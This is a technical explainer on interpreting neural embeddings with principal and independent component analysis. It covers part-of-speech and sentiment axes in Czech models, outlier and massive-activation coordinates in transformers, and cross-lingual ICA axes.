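In the encoder, the first component separated verbs from nouns, and the third separated adjectives, and to some extent adverbs, from nouns and verbs. In the decoder, the first component ran from nouns to adjectives, with verbs and adverbs in the middle. The second separated verbs from the rest, and the seventh correlated with adverbs. The correlations with part of speech were stronger in the decoder than in the encoder.

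In word2vec, the first components did not clearly separate parts of speech. Nouns and verbs separated only in the third to fifth components, even though the probe had labelled word2vec embeddings about as well as the other embeddings.

The histograms and plots also showed groups that Musil had not looked for. Some of the translation model's nouns formed a separate cluster, a sample of which was almost entirely names, such as Bush, Gordon and Hermiona (the Czech form of Hermione). In word2vec, the verbs fell into several clusters, including one of infinitives such as "říct" (to say) and one of modal verbs such as "musí" (must). Musil found these groups by reading the words, without any labels for names or modal verbs.

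### The triangle in the sentiment model

Musil's fifth set of embeddings came from a sentiment classifier trained on comments from the Czech film database. The classifier was a convolutional network, which processes short runs of words, and its embeddings had 300 coordinates. No component had a correlation above 0.068 with any part of speech, less than a tenth of the strongest correlations in the other models, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because the vocabulary was also different. The probe for part of speech did not converge (its training never settled on a solution). This is consistent with the embeddings containing little information about part of speech, but doesn't prove it.

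When Musil plotted the words with the first component as the horizontal axis and the second as the vertical axis, they filled a triangle:

- **Bottom right.** This corner contained "geniální" (brilliant), "skvostný" (magnificent) and *Titanic*. It also contained the number 95, because users often give films a percentage score.
- **Bottom left.** Here were "stupidita" (stupidity), "horšího" (worse) and *Kameňák*, a well-known Czech comedy with a score of 29% in the database.
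- **Top.** Words here included "průměrné" (average) and "nezajímavé" (uninteresting).
- **Middle of the bottom edge.** Here were "naprosto" (absolutely) and "největší" (biggest), which are neither good nor bad but strengthen the word that follows.

Musil concluded that the first component runs from bad to good and that the second tracks intensity, with the mildest words at the top. If so, the words form a triangle because a word in the top left or top right corner would have to be both mild and strongly negative or positive, and there are hardly any such words. The three words in the worked example form the same shape. Their scores on the two components are uncorrelated, as PCA guarantees, but not independent, because a word near the top of the triangle has to be near the middle of the scale from bad to good.

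Musil named these axes by reading a sample of words and did not report correlations with ratings of sentiment or intensity. An axis from bad to good is unsurprising in this model, so the words are reasonable support for it. Intensity is a less obvious label and, by Hollis and Westbury's standard, needs more evidence than a word list.

Sentiment does not dominate embeddings by default. In the word2vec embeddings that Hollis and Westbury studied, pleasantness was the fifth component. *The Expressive Power of Word Embeddings* (2013) used PCA to reduce general-purpose embeddings to a single number per word. This removed much of the information about sentiment, but classifiers could still predict grammatical number and gender better than chance. These models differ from Musil's, but the results support the idea that the training task made sentiment prominent in Musil's.

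### From organisation to importance

For both part of speech and sentiment, Musil calls the PCA result stronger than a successful probe because it shows that the feature organises the space, not just that a classifier can infer the feature from it. Mareček and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they claim that component analysis can show which features are important for a task.

The argument is that the vectors start out random, so if verbs and nouns end up far apart along the direction in which words vary most, training has moved them apart, which suggests that distinguishing them helps with the task. A probe's success can't support this conclusion, because the probe may rely on a direction in which the words hardly vary. In the comparison with word2vec, models with similar probe scores had quite different leading components, so this distinction matters in practice.

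But the evidence is a correlation between scores and labels, and the translation encoder might separate verbs from nouns because of a related property, such as their endings or usual position in a sentence. Musil also does not report how much of the variance each component explains. Saying that the first component organises the space makes sense if it explains 40% of the variance, but is much less convincing if it explains 2%.

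The variance along a direction also doesn't measure how much the network uses it. Rotating all the vectors leaves their PCA scores the same, apart from possible changes of sign, but stretching them changes the scores. If we double the embeddings along one direction and halve the next layer's weights for it, the network's output stays the same but the variance along that direction quadruples, so a minor component could become the first. The order of the components therefore depends on which of many equivalent versions of the network training produces.

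Musil partly addressed this by training the recurrent encoder from three random starting points. The pattern of correlations with part of speech was the same each time, apart from a change of sign, so the structure is a regular result of training rather than an accident of the starting values. Training could still regularly produce high variance along directions that matter little to the output, so researchers need to test whether high-variance components affect the output.

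### Are two components enough for sentiment?

Musil proposed such a test for the sentiment model in 2021, after suggesting that the two components might be all the information that the network uses. The idea was to keep only a word's scores on the first two components, *z₁* and *z₂*, and replace its embedding with

x′ = μ + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂

Musil would then retrain the rest of the network and measure the change in performance. If performance stayed the same, two numbers per word would be enough for the task. That would not prove that the original network never used the other 298 components, because the retrained layers could learn to do the task without them.

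Musil did not report a result, and nobody else appears to have published one. *Semantic Components in Large Language Models* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the same institute in Prague, uses independent component analysis instead. General-purpose embeddings would probably fail the test, because *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019) found that accuracy on nine sentence-classification tasks kept improving until about 200 of the 300 components were included.

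The closest evidence comes from studies of recurrent networks that classify English reviews. These studies applied PCA to the networks' hidden states, the vectors a network updates after each word, rather than to its static embeddings. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks to label reviews as positive or negative. In their main example, two or three components explained about 90% of the variance. In untrained networks reading the same reviews, the variance was spread over many more components, so training produced the low dimensionality.

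Along the main direction, words such as "amazing" moved the hidden state one way, "horrible" moved it the other way, and neutral words barely moved it. A change along this direction persisted for around 1,000 words, much longer than the average review of about 175, while changes in most other directions faded quickly. The network was keeping a running total of the evidence. The direction also lined up with the weights that turn the final hidden state into a prediction, so movement along it directly changes the output. This is better evidence of the direction's importance than variance alone.

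Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues extended the analysis to star ratings in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020). In a network that predicted one to five stars for Yelp reviews, two components accounted for more than 98% of the variance, and a review's position on them almost completely determined the predicted rating. The two dimensions roughly matched sentiment and intensity, as in Musil's model. For example, "horrible" had a different effect from several occurrences of "poor". When Aitken and colleagues trained networks on artificial reviews, they reproduced the pattern only when the words had separate scores for sentiment and intensity. This supports Musil's label for the second axis, although they did not remove the other components and retrain the network.

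Their results also suggest another explanation for the triangle. When a network sorted news articles into three topics, its hidden states filled a triangle with one corner for each topic. The softmax function depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 5, 3 and 2. A choice among three classes therefore depends on only two numbers. In general, a network that chooses among *N* unrelated classes needs *N* − 1 numbers. A choice among five star ratings would then require four, but two were enough because the ratings are ordered and reviews with neighbouring ratings share much of their vocabulary.

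Musil describes sentiment analysis as deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. If the Czech classifier used those three labels, each corner of the triangle may hold the words that are evidence for one label. The second dimension could still represent intensity, since a mild word is good evidence of a neutral comment. But it might then exist because the dataset has a neutral label, and a model trained on only positive and negative comments might not have it.

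Aitken and colleagues found similar structure without a neural network, by counting how often each word appeared in reviews with each star rating. Two dimensions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in those counts. In these classifiers, the leading components reflect how words are distributed across the labels in the training data, so they relate fairly directly to the task.

Researchers still apply this approach to classifiers, such as those that identify what a user wants in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026). But Aitken and colleagues note that a network can't model language or translate just by adding up evidence. Their explanation of the sentiment components therefore doesn't apply to the noun and verb components of Musil's translation model.

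## Are the components with the most variance the most important?

A linear probe can predict a property perfectly from a set of vectors even when their first principal component contains no information about it. Suppose four words have the embeddings (10, 1), (−10, 1), (10, −1) and (−10, −1), and a word is a noun if its second coordinate is positive and a verb if it is negative. The first coordinate has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The first principal component is therefore the first coordinate, which accounts for 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance. Each class has one word at 10 and one at −10 on that component, so it contains no information about part of speech. A linear probe that uses the second coordinate labels every word correctly.

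Distances are just as misleading here. Each word is 2 away from its nearest neighbour, which belongs to the other class, and 20 away from the other word in its own class.

Neither method shows what a network does with these vectors. Suppose the next step computes a single number, y = a·x, where *a* holds the weights. Because principal components are uncorrelated, the variance of the output is

Var(y) = Σᵢ (a·vᵢ)² λᵢ

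Each component contributes its variance, *λᵢ*, multiplied by the square of the network's weight on that component, *aᵢ*. If a = (0, 1), the first component contributes nothing and the second contributes 1. If a = (1, 0), the first contributes 100, and the probe has found something the network ignores. If a = (0.1, 1), they contribute equally. PCA measures only *λᵢ*, so its ranking is reliable only if the weights don't offset the differences in variance.

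### Removing the top components of word vectors

In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) improved standard word embeddings by removing the directions with the most variance. They subtracted the mean vector, which was about a third as long as a typical word2vec vector, and then projected out the first few principal components. As a rule of thumb, they removed one component per hundred dimensions. From 300-dimensional embeddings, they removed three components for word2vec and two for GloVe.

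They then compared the similarity of the vectors with people's judgements of how similar words or sentences are. The table gives correlations multiplied by 100, except for analogies, where it gives accuracy.

| Test | word2vec, before / after | GloVe, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 53.7 / 54.3 | 46.4 / 52.0 |
| SimLex-999 word pairs | 44.2 / 45.1 | 40.8 / 45.0 |
| RG65 word pairs | 76.1 / 78.3 | 77.0 / 74.4 |
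| Sentence pairs | 60.9 / 61.5 | 49.2 / 56.8 |
| Analogies | 72.9 / 73.4 | 76.9 / 77.2 |

The gains were small for word2vec and larger for GloVe, although GloVe got worse on one small test. Mu and Viswanath also retrained text classifiers on the processed vectors and reported better results in 34 of 40 comparisons. But they tried removing between zero and four components and reported the best result, which favours the processed vectors.

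The top two components encoded much of the information about a word's frequency. Frequency interferes with judging whether two words have similar meanings, so removing it helps. But a model needs information about which words are common to predict the next word. The experiment therefore shows that high-variance components can be unimportant, or even harmful, for one use of the vectors, but not that they are unimportant to a network trained with them.

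### A few coordinates can dominate a transformer's vectors

In transformers, much of the variance can lie in a handful of single coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called them "rogue dimensions" and measured their effect on cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

Because this is a sum over coordinates, we can calculate how much each one contributes. In GPT-2's final layer, three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97% of the average similarity between random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the final layer of XLNet, another transformer from the same period, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. That coordinate adds about 180² = 32,400 to the sum for any two tokens. The other 767 add about 460 to each vector's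 squared length, so even unrelated tokens have a similarity of roughly 32,400/32,860, or 0.99.

The same coordinates also affected which tokens looked similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel dropped one coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the new similarities between tokens explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, compared with 99.8% for word2vec.

To test whether the model's output depended on these coordinates, they set one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measured the change in predicted word probabilities. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated similarity made almost no difference. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on similarity and its effect on the output was smaller in BERT.

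Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) seem to have found the opposite in *BERT Busters*. They looked at layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, then multiplies every coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. In BERT-base, two coordinates had unusually large factors and constants in at least half of the layers. The researchers set the factors and constants of these two coordinates to zero in all twelve layers, which changed 48 of the model's roughly 110 million parameters. They did the same in other models and compared the results with the effect of disabling the same number of random coordinates. The table gives the loss in predicting hidden words (lower is better).

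| Model | Full model | Random coordinates disabled | Outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because Timkey and van Schijndel changed one layer near the end, while Kovaleva and colleagues changed every layer. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's two outliers only in the last layer, they also saw little harm. Disabling them in the last two layers raised the loss to 2.67, and the damage grew as they included earlier layers.

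The two studies also measured importance differently. Timkey and van Schijndel compared each coordinate's share of the similarity with its share of the total influence on the output. With 768 coordinates, the average share of influence is 0.13%, so a coordinate with ten times that influence would still look negligible beside its 76% share of the similarity. They also note that removing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than removing an ordinary one.

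If a coordinate's value is always close to 180, setting it to zero removes a large constant as well as the small variation around it. Variance measures only the variation, so a test of whether variance matters has to leave the constant in place.

### Constants that a model can't do without

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found at most four enormous values among the roughly 40,000 numbers in a layer's vectors for a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B. These values always occurred in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest varied little relative to its size, averaging 2,557 across texts with a standard deviation of 141. The median size of a value was about 0.2.

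Setting these four values to zero in one early layer raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among, from 5.47 to infinity. Its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. When Sun and colleagues instead replaced each value with its average, the perplexity stayed at 5.47 and the accuracy at 69%, so the model depends on these values being large but not on their variation.

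Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
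| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing the values with averages harmed none of these models, but the effect of zeroing them ranged from slight damage to complete failure. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would fail.

Some of the damage probably comes from normalisation. Llama models divide each vector by its root mean square before a layer reads it. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is 2,600 and the rest are about 0.2. The root mean square is then 2,600/64, or about 41, and the ordinary coordinates shrink to 0.005. Setting the large value to zero reduces the root mean square to 0.2, so the ordinary coordinates become 1, about 200 times their usual size after normalisation. Later layers also attend heavily to the tokens with massive values, and what they read from those tokens is nearly the same for every text.

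These values can easily make PCA misleading. A coordinate that is 2,557 at the first of 4,096 tokens and near zero at the rest has a variance of about 1,600, while the ordinary coordinates that Sun and colleagues measured had variances below 1. The first principal component of such vectors would probably do little more than distinguish the first token from the others. It would have enormous variance, and the model's performance might collapse without it, but we would learn nothing from it about how the model represents language. Projecting it out would be much closer to Sun and colleagues' zeroing test than to their averaging test, because the coordinate's average over *all* tokens is only about 0.6.

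Massive values are still common. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found them in all 12 models it examined from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small models were given a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the massive values reappeared inside it. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model family, *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports no massive values, only coordinates that are fairly large for most tokens, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the model still relies on massive values at the first token.

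*Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) examined the weights with which later layers read these coordinates. In three Llama-style models and Qwen3 1.7B, most of the matrices that read a layer's input gave the massive coordinates unusually small weights, although the layers kept adding to those coordinates. Here, small weights offset high variance. The paper calls this "read-blindness", which is a bit strong. On its scale, 0.5 is average and 1 means that a matrix ignores the coordinate. The matrix that selects what attention passes on typically scored about 0.75, which corresponds to a third of the average squared weight, even in the layer where the weight is smallest.

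Some outliers do have an identifiable function. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studies coordinates in the last layer that are extreme for at least half of all inputs, not just at special tokens. Zeroing 12 of them in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 cut its accuracy in predicting the next token from 49.2% to 41.8%. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, zeroing 38 cut it from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 points. With only its 12 outliers left, the Llama model predicted 150 different tokens instead of 8,034, and most of the 150 were very common, such as "in" and the comma.

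So these outliers push the model towards frequent words, much as the top components of word2vec and GloVe encode frequency. Removing frequency made the word vectors better at measuring similarity, but it made most of these models worse at prediction. The exceptions were a Gemma model and an OPT model, which lost less than half a point, closer to what Timkey and van Schijndel saw in GPT-2.

### Equal roles, unequal variance

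Nobody knows the full list of features that a large language model computes, so researchers can't easily check whether variance matches importance across all of them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, avoided this problem by choosing the features themselves. They trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones to give two answers. The easy answer was the value of one input. The hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd:

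easy = A  hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The remaining inputs were noise. The networks learned to answer both questions perfectly on new lists, and each feature determined exactly one output, so the two features were equally important to the task. But a follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

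Part of the gap arose because networks learn the easy feature first. When the researchers trained them on the hard one first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. A hard feature can also take several forms that aren't linear transformations of one another, which spreads its variance over more directions. Frequency also affected variance, which was lower for a feature present in 10% of the examples than for an equally simple one present in half of them.

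In a plot of the first two components, the points formed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with no visible sign of the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still got every easy answer right but was at chance on the hard ones. It needed at least four components to do better than chance on those. Training the network on more easy features pushed the hard feature into later components.

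Representational similarity analysis has the same weakness. Researchers calculate the distances between all pairs of inputs in each of two systems, then correlate the two lists. For the four words from the beginning of this section, the distances have a correlation of 1.00, to two decimal places, with those in a system that keeps only the first coordinate and has no information about part of speech. The correlation with a system that keeps only part of speech is −0.50. Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that two trained networks that both computed hard features could look less like each other than like a network that computed only easy ones.

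In transformers trained to answer questions about English sentences, the identity of a noun accounted for much more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, and the sentiment of a sentence accounted for more than its tense. Features with many possible values tended to account for more variance than features with two. Many linguistic features have only two or three values, so they may be easy to miss in a PCA plot.

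The bias doesn't always favour the simple feature. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster. In the small networks, one combination of training settings produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming its direction is always the same.

This weakens the evidence from Musil's Czech embeddings. Part of speech may appear in the translation encoder's leading components because it matters to translation, or because it is simple, common and learned early. Its absence from word2vec's leading components is equally weak evidence that it is unimportant to word2vec.

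### When variance is a fair guide, and how to check

Variance is the right measure of importance when the goal is to compress vectors with the least average squared error, because keeping the components with the most variance achieves this. It is also a fair guide when the network gives the components similar weights. If the components feed into a linear output, researchers can check this by multiplying each component's variance by its squared weight. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had similar evidence for their sentiment networks, in which the main direction lined up with the output weights.

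Variance is a poor guide to importance when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, or when the features differ in frequency, difficulty or number of values. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation corrects the first problem, and in almost every layer of the models Timkey and van Schijndel tested, it brought similarities closer to human judgements. But it doesn't show which components matter. In the four-word example, it gives both coordinates a variance of 1, so every direction has the same variance and PCA can't rank them.

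The deciding test of a component's importance is to replace its score with an average, without changing the rest of the trained network, and measure how much the output changes. The average has to come from the same kind of position, such as first tokens, or the test may remove a constant that the model depends on. Retraining the network afterwards would make the test misleading, because the network can learn to do without the component. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's two outliers before training it on new tasks, its scores fell by at most 2.9 points on any task, but disabling them after that training lowered scores by up to 44 points.

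Lampinen and colleagues ran a more specific test for a known feature, shifting each input's vector along the difference between the average vectors with and without the feature. This reversed the network's output for that feature on every input, and left its output for the other feature unchanged unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one, as expected if the output weights make up for its low variance.

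Such tests cover only the directions researchers choose. As Lampinen and colleagues point out in their follow-up, testing only the top components in a PCA ranking can confirm that those components matter and still miss others that matter just as much. For the Czech translation encoder, researchers would therefore need to average out the component that separates nouns from verbs, see whether the translations get worse, and then do the same for components with very little variance.

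## What does independent component analysis find that principal components miss?

Independent component analysis (ICA) separates features by the shape of their distribution, so it can find meaningful axes even in data that vary equally in every direction. PCA ranks directions by variance, so it can't rank them in such data. If we divide each coordinate in the earlier four-word example by its standard deviation, the words lie at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The variance is then equal in every direction, but the second coordinate still separates the nouns from the verbs.

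Call the two coordinates *s₁* and *s₂*. They are independent sources: each is +1 or −1 equally often, and knowing one gives no information about the other. Now suppose that a network's vectors contain the same sources rotated by 45 degrees:

x₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2  x₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

A direction at angle *θ* to the first source gives each word the score y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ. The variance of these scores is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 at every angle, so PCA may return mixtures of the sources instead of the sources themselves.

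The shape of the distribution does depend on the angle. One measure of shape is excess kurtosis, which for scores with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 is

kurt(y) = E(y⁴) − 3

where *E* is the average over all words. It is 0 for a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), negative for flat or two-humped distributions, and positive when most values are near zero and a few are far out.

| Direction | Scores of the four words | Average of y⁴ | Excess kurtosis |
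|---|---|---|---|
| Along a source | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 22.5 degrees away | −1.31, −0.54, 0.54, 1.31 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 45 degrees away | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | 2 | −1 |

*Independent Component Analysis*, a standard tutorial by Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), gives two rules that let us calculate the kurtosis at any angle θ. The kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by *α* multiplies its kurtosis by α⁴. Here the kurtosis at angle θ is −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is furthest from zero along the sources.

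By the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution, so a mixture is usually more Gaussian than the variables in it. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore undoes the mixing by searching for the least Gaussian directions. Engineers first used ICA on problems like separating the voices of two people speaking at once, given recordings from two microphones that each pick up both voices.

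The mixtures *x₁* and *x₂* are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever *x₁* is √2, *x₂* has to be 0. PCA guarantees only that its components are uncorrelated.

ICA can recover all the sources only if at most one of them is Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance form a cloud of points that looks the same from every angle, so the original axes can't be recovered from the data.

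### Centre, whiten, rotate

The algorithm first subtracts the mean vector. It then whitens the data, usually by running PCA and dividing each component by its standard deviation, so that every direction has a variance of 1. Finally, it rotates the whitened vectors to make the scores on each axis as non-Gaussian as possible.

The usual program for the rotation is FastICA. It starts from a random direction *w* of length 1 and repeats the update

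w ← E[z g(w·z)] − E[g′(w·z)] w

rescaling *w* to length 1 each time. Here *z* is a whitened vector, and *g* is the derivative of the function that measures non-Gaussianity, with *g′* as its own derivative. For kurtosis, g(y) = y³, apart from a constant factor.

In the example, suppose *w* has weights *a* and *b* on the two sources. The update turns them into −2a³ and −2b³, so each step cubes the ratio b/a. If *w* starts 30 degrees from the first source, two steps reduce the ratio from 0.58 to 0.19 to 0.007, and the angle to 11 degrees and then 0.4. The sign of *w* flips at every step, which doesn't matter because an axis can point either way. To find further components, FastICA keeps the directions at right angles to one another. Most users replace kurtosis with a function that grows more slowly, such as log cosh(y), because the fourth power gives extreme values too much influence.

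Whitening removes the differences in variance, so ICA doesn't rank its components. This loses a convenient ordering, but PCA's ordering can change when the embeddings are stretched, even if the network's output stays the same. ICA avoids this problem because whitening cancels the stretch and the final rotation cancels any remaining rotation. In principle, versions of a network that are equivalent in this way give the same independent components, apart from their order and signs.

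ICA also favours different features. For a yes-or-no feature that a proportion *p* of the words have, the excess kurtosis is

1/(p(1 − p)) − 6

If a fraction p of the vocabulary has a binary feature, the feature's variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when half the words have it. Its excess kurtosis is 95 for a topic that covers 1% of the vocabulary, but only 0.25 for a category that covers a fifth of it, as verbs might. The second value is almost the same as for a Gaussian, which has an excess kurtosis of 0. We should therefore expect PCA to bring out broad divisions and ICA to bring out narrow topics.

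Independent component analysis may need a great deal of data to find faint features. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) proves that FastICA needs about d⁴ samples to find one non-Gaussian direction hidden among *d* dimensions of Gaussian noise. For 300 dimensions, that is 8.1 billion samples. Real data can need far fewer. On patches of photographs, which are strongly non-Gaussian, FastICA found a direction with about d² samples. Word embeddings may be similar, but for 300 dimensions d² is still 90,000, and a vocabulary may have only 50,000 words.

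### What do the components of word2vec stand for?

In *Independent Components of Word Embeddings Represent Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2022) trained 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings on a large English corpus, mostly news, and extracted 512 independent components. An annotator read the 50 most extreme words at each end of each component, along with the words for which that component was the largest.

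The annotator found a meaning at one end of 378 components, at both ends of 15 and at neither end of 119. Most words scored near zero, and a small group scored far out on one side. These components are therefore more like features that a word either has or lacks than like the scale from bad to good in Musil's sentiment model. Of the 378, 35 concerned sports, 28 numbers, 26 countries and 13 individual US states. Another component grouped the surnames of famous people called David. These categories are narrow, as expected from the kurtosis formula, and they reflect what newspapers write about.

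FastICA starts from random directions, so a second run gives somewhat different components. Most of the components with a meaning had a close counterpart in the second run, but most of the others did not. This is good evidence that many of the 119 are noise, which can happen because ICA returns as many components as the user requests, even if the data contain fewer sources. The annotator also missed at least one real pattern, a component for words from a single author's blog posts, which made sense only after a search of the corpus.

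A list of words can seem to have a theme when it doesn't, so Musil and Mareček also used a word-intruder test. People see the four most extreme words at one end of a component, plus a fifth word from the top 10% of another component, and pick the word that doesn't belong. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Musil and Mareček's revised paper, *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022), added more annotators and a test with GPT-3.5. The table gives the number of intruders found at the 1,024 ends.

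| Judge | word2vec coordinates | Principal components | Independent components |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator, first paper | 369 (36%) | Not tested | 475 (46%) |
| Average of three annotators, revised paper | 317 (31%) | Not tested | 426 (42%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 (28%) | 274 (27%) | 467 (46%) |

The score of 46% should be judged against a ceiling of about 52%, because most components have a meaning at only one end. There are 378 components with a meaning at one end and 15 with a meaning at both, which gives 408 meaningful ends. Someone who found the intruder at all 408 and guessed at the other 616 would be right about 531 times out of 1,024, or 52%.

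The low score for PCA is consistent with Musil's earlier success with it. Musil and Mareček suggest that PCA packs as much information as possible into a few components and leaves the rest as noise. This test gives all 512 components equal weight, and the first few may well be readable even if most of the others aren't.

Multiplying a word's scores on two components finds words that have both features. In embeddings trained on fiction, the highest products for "sound" and "animals" included "growl", "barking" and "purr". In the news embeddings, France and tennis gave the player Monfils. Japan gave Nakajima, a name shared by three different people, when combined with football, Formula 1 or basketball. The method also returns words even when no word has both features. China and Formula 1 gave "melamine", probably because a very high score on one component can make up for a low score on the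 other.

These results don't carry over easily to contextual models. When Musil and Mareček averaged BERT's vectors over all the occurrences of each token, many components grouped word fragments that began or ended with a particular letter. Averaging the vectors of each word's fragments produced components that grouped words sharing a fragment, often a short one with no meaning of its own. The least Gaussian directions in these vectors reflected how the tokenizer had split the words.

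### Do different languages have the same components?

If a component reflects meaning rather than an accident of one corpus, it should reappear in embeddings trained on other text. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran ICA separately on fastText embeddings of English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. The embeddings for each language had 300 dimensions and covered 50,000 words.

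They used dictionaries only afterwards, to match the axes. For English and Spanish, they correlated each of the 300 English components with each of the 300 Spanish ones across pairs of translated words. They paired the two with the highest correlation, then the next highest, and so on. The best-matched axes in all seven languages included ones for first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants, and meals. Picking the highest of 90,000 correlations will produce some good matches by luck, but the same procedure gave noticeably weaker matches for principal components.

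The axes also carry enough information to find some translations. The table gives the percentage of English words whose nearest neighbour in the other language was a correct translation, averaged over five European languages. The last column gives the same percentage after each set of embeddings was randomly rotated and stretched.

| Method | Original embeddings | After random distortion |
|---|---|---|
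| Any linear map, trained on translations | 84.7 | 55.3 |
| Rotation only, trained on translations | 85.0 | 18.7 |
| ICA | 19.5 | 18.6 |
| PCA | 0.9 | 0.6 |

ICA scored almost the same before and after the distortion, as the argument about stretching predicts. Yamagiwa and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to the supervised methods, but it was comparable only to the rotation, and only on the distorted embeddings. On the original embeddings, the supervised maps were more than four times as accurate as ICA.

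Yamagiwa and colleagues also matched fastText's axes with those of BERT's contextual vectors, and the best matches included first names, ships and the sea, verbs, and numbers. This seems to conflict with Musil and Mareček's finding that some components tracked word fragments. One likely reason is that Yamagiwa and colleagues took their 100,000 vectors from running text, where common whole words dominate, while Musil and Mareček's averages gave a rare fragment as much weight as a common word. Matching also ranks the axes most similar to fastText's first, so many of BERT's other axes could still track fragments.

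Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, applied a stricter test to the same kind of embeddings. They ran ICA ten times each on English, Chinese and Japanese embeddings and grouped similar components into 300 clusters per language. A cluster scored well if its members resembled one another much more than they resembled other components. Only 118 clusters passed the 0.8 threshold in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese.

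Li and colleagues then took the 118 best components from each language and tested statistically for matches. For Japanese, this meant including 54 components below the threshold. They found 47 groups, 26 of which included all three languages, on themes such as religion, film, fishing and war. They see this as support for universal axes of meaning. The evidence is good for a few dozen shared topics, but the 26 groups cover less than a tenth of the 300 components.

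Five trilingual people also judged whether the matched axes were similar enough. Their agreement was only fair, at 70% compared with 53% expected by chance. This figure doesn't show how many matches they accepted.

In a multilingual model, independent components can capture which language a text is in. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, studied 25 models that turn a whole text into a single vector. In one strong multilingual model, the difference between English sentences and their French translations was concentrated in peaks at very few of 32 independent components. A weaker model had no such peaks. Other kinds of paired text produced similar peaks, and the size of the peaks correlated well with the models' scores on a question-answering test (0.81) but not on a summarisation test (0.18). With many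 components, the peaks disappeared or the algorithm failed to converge.

### How independent are independent components?

ICA finds the least dependent axes it can, but nothing guarantees that a linear method can make them fully independent. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured what was left in word2vec embeddings with

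E(Sᵢ² Sⱼ²)

where *Sᵢ* and *Sⱼ* are words' scores on two components. Since each component has a variance of 1, independent components give a value of 1. In the example with four words, the sources give 1 and the 45-degree mixtures give 0, because one of the two scores is always 0.

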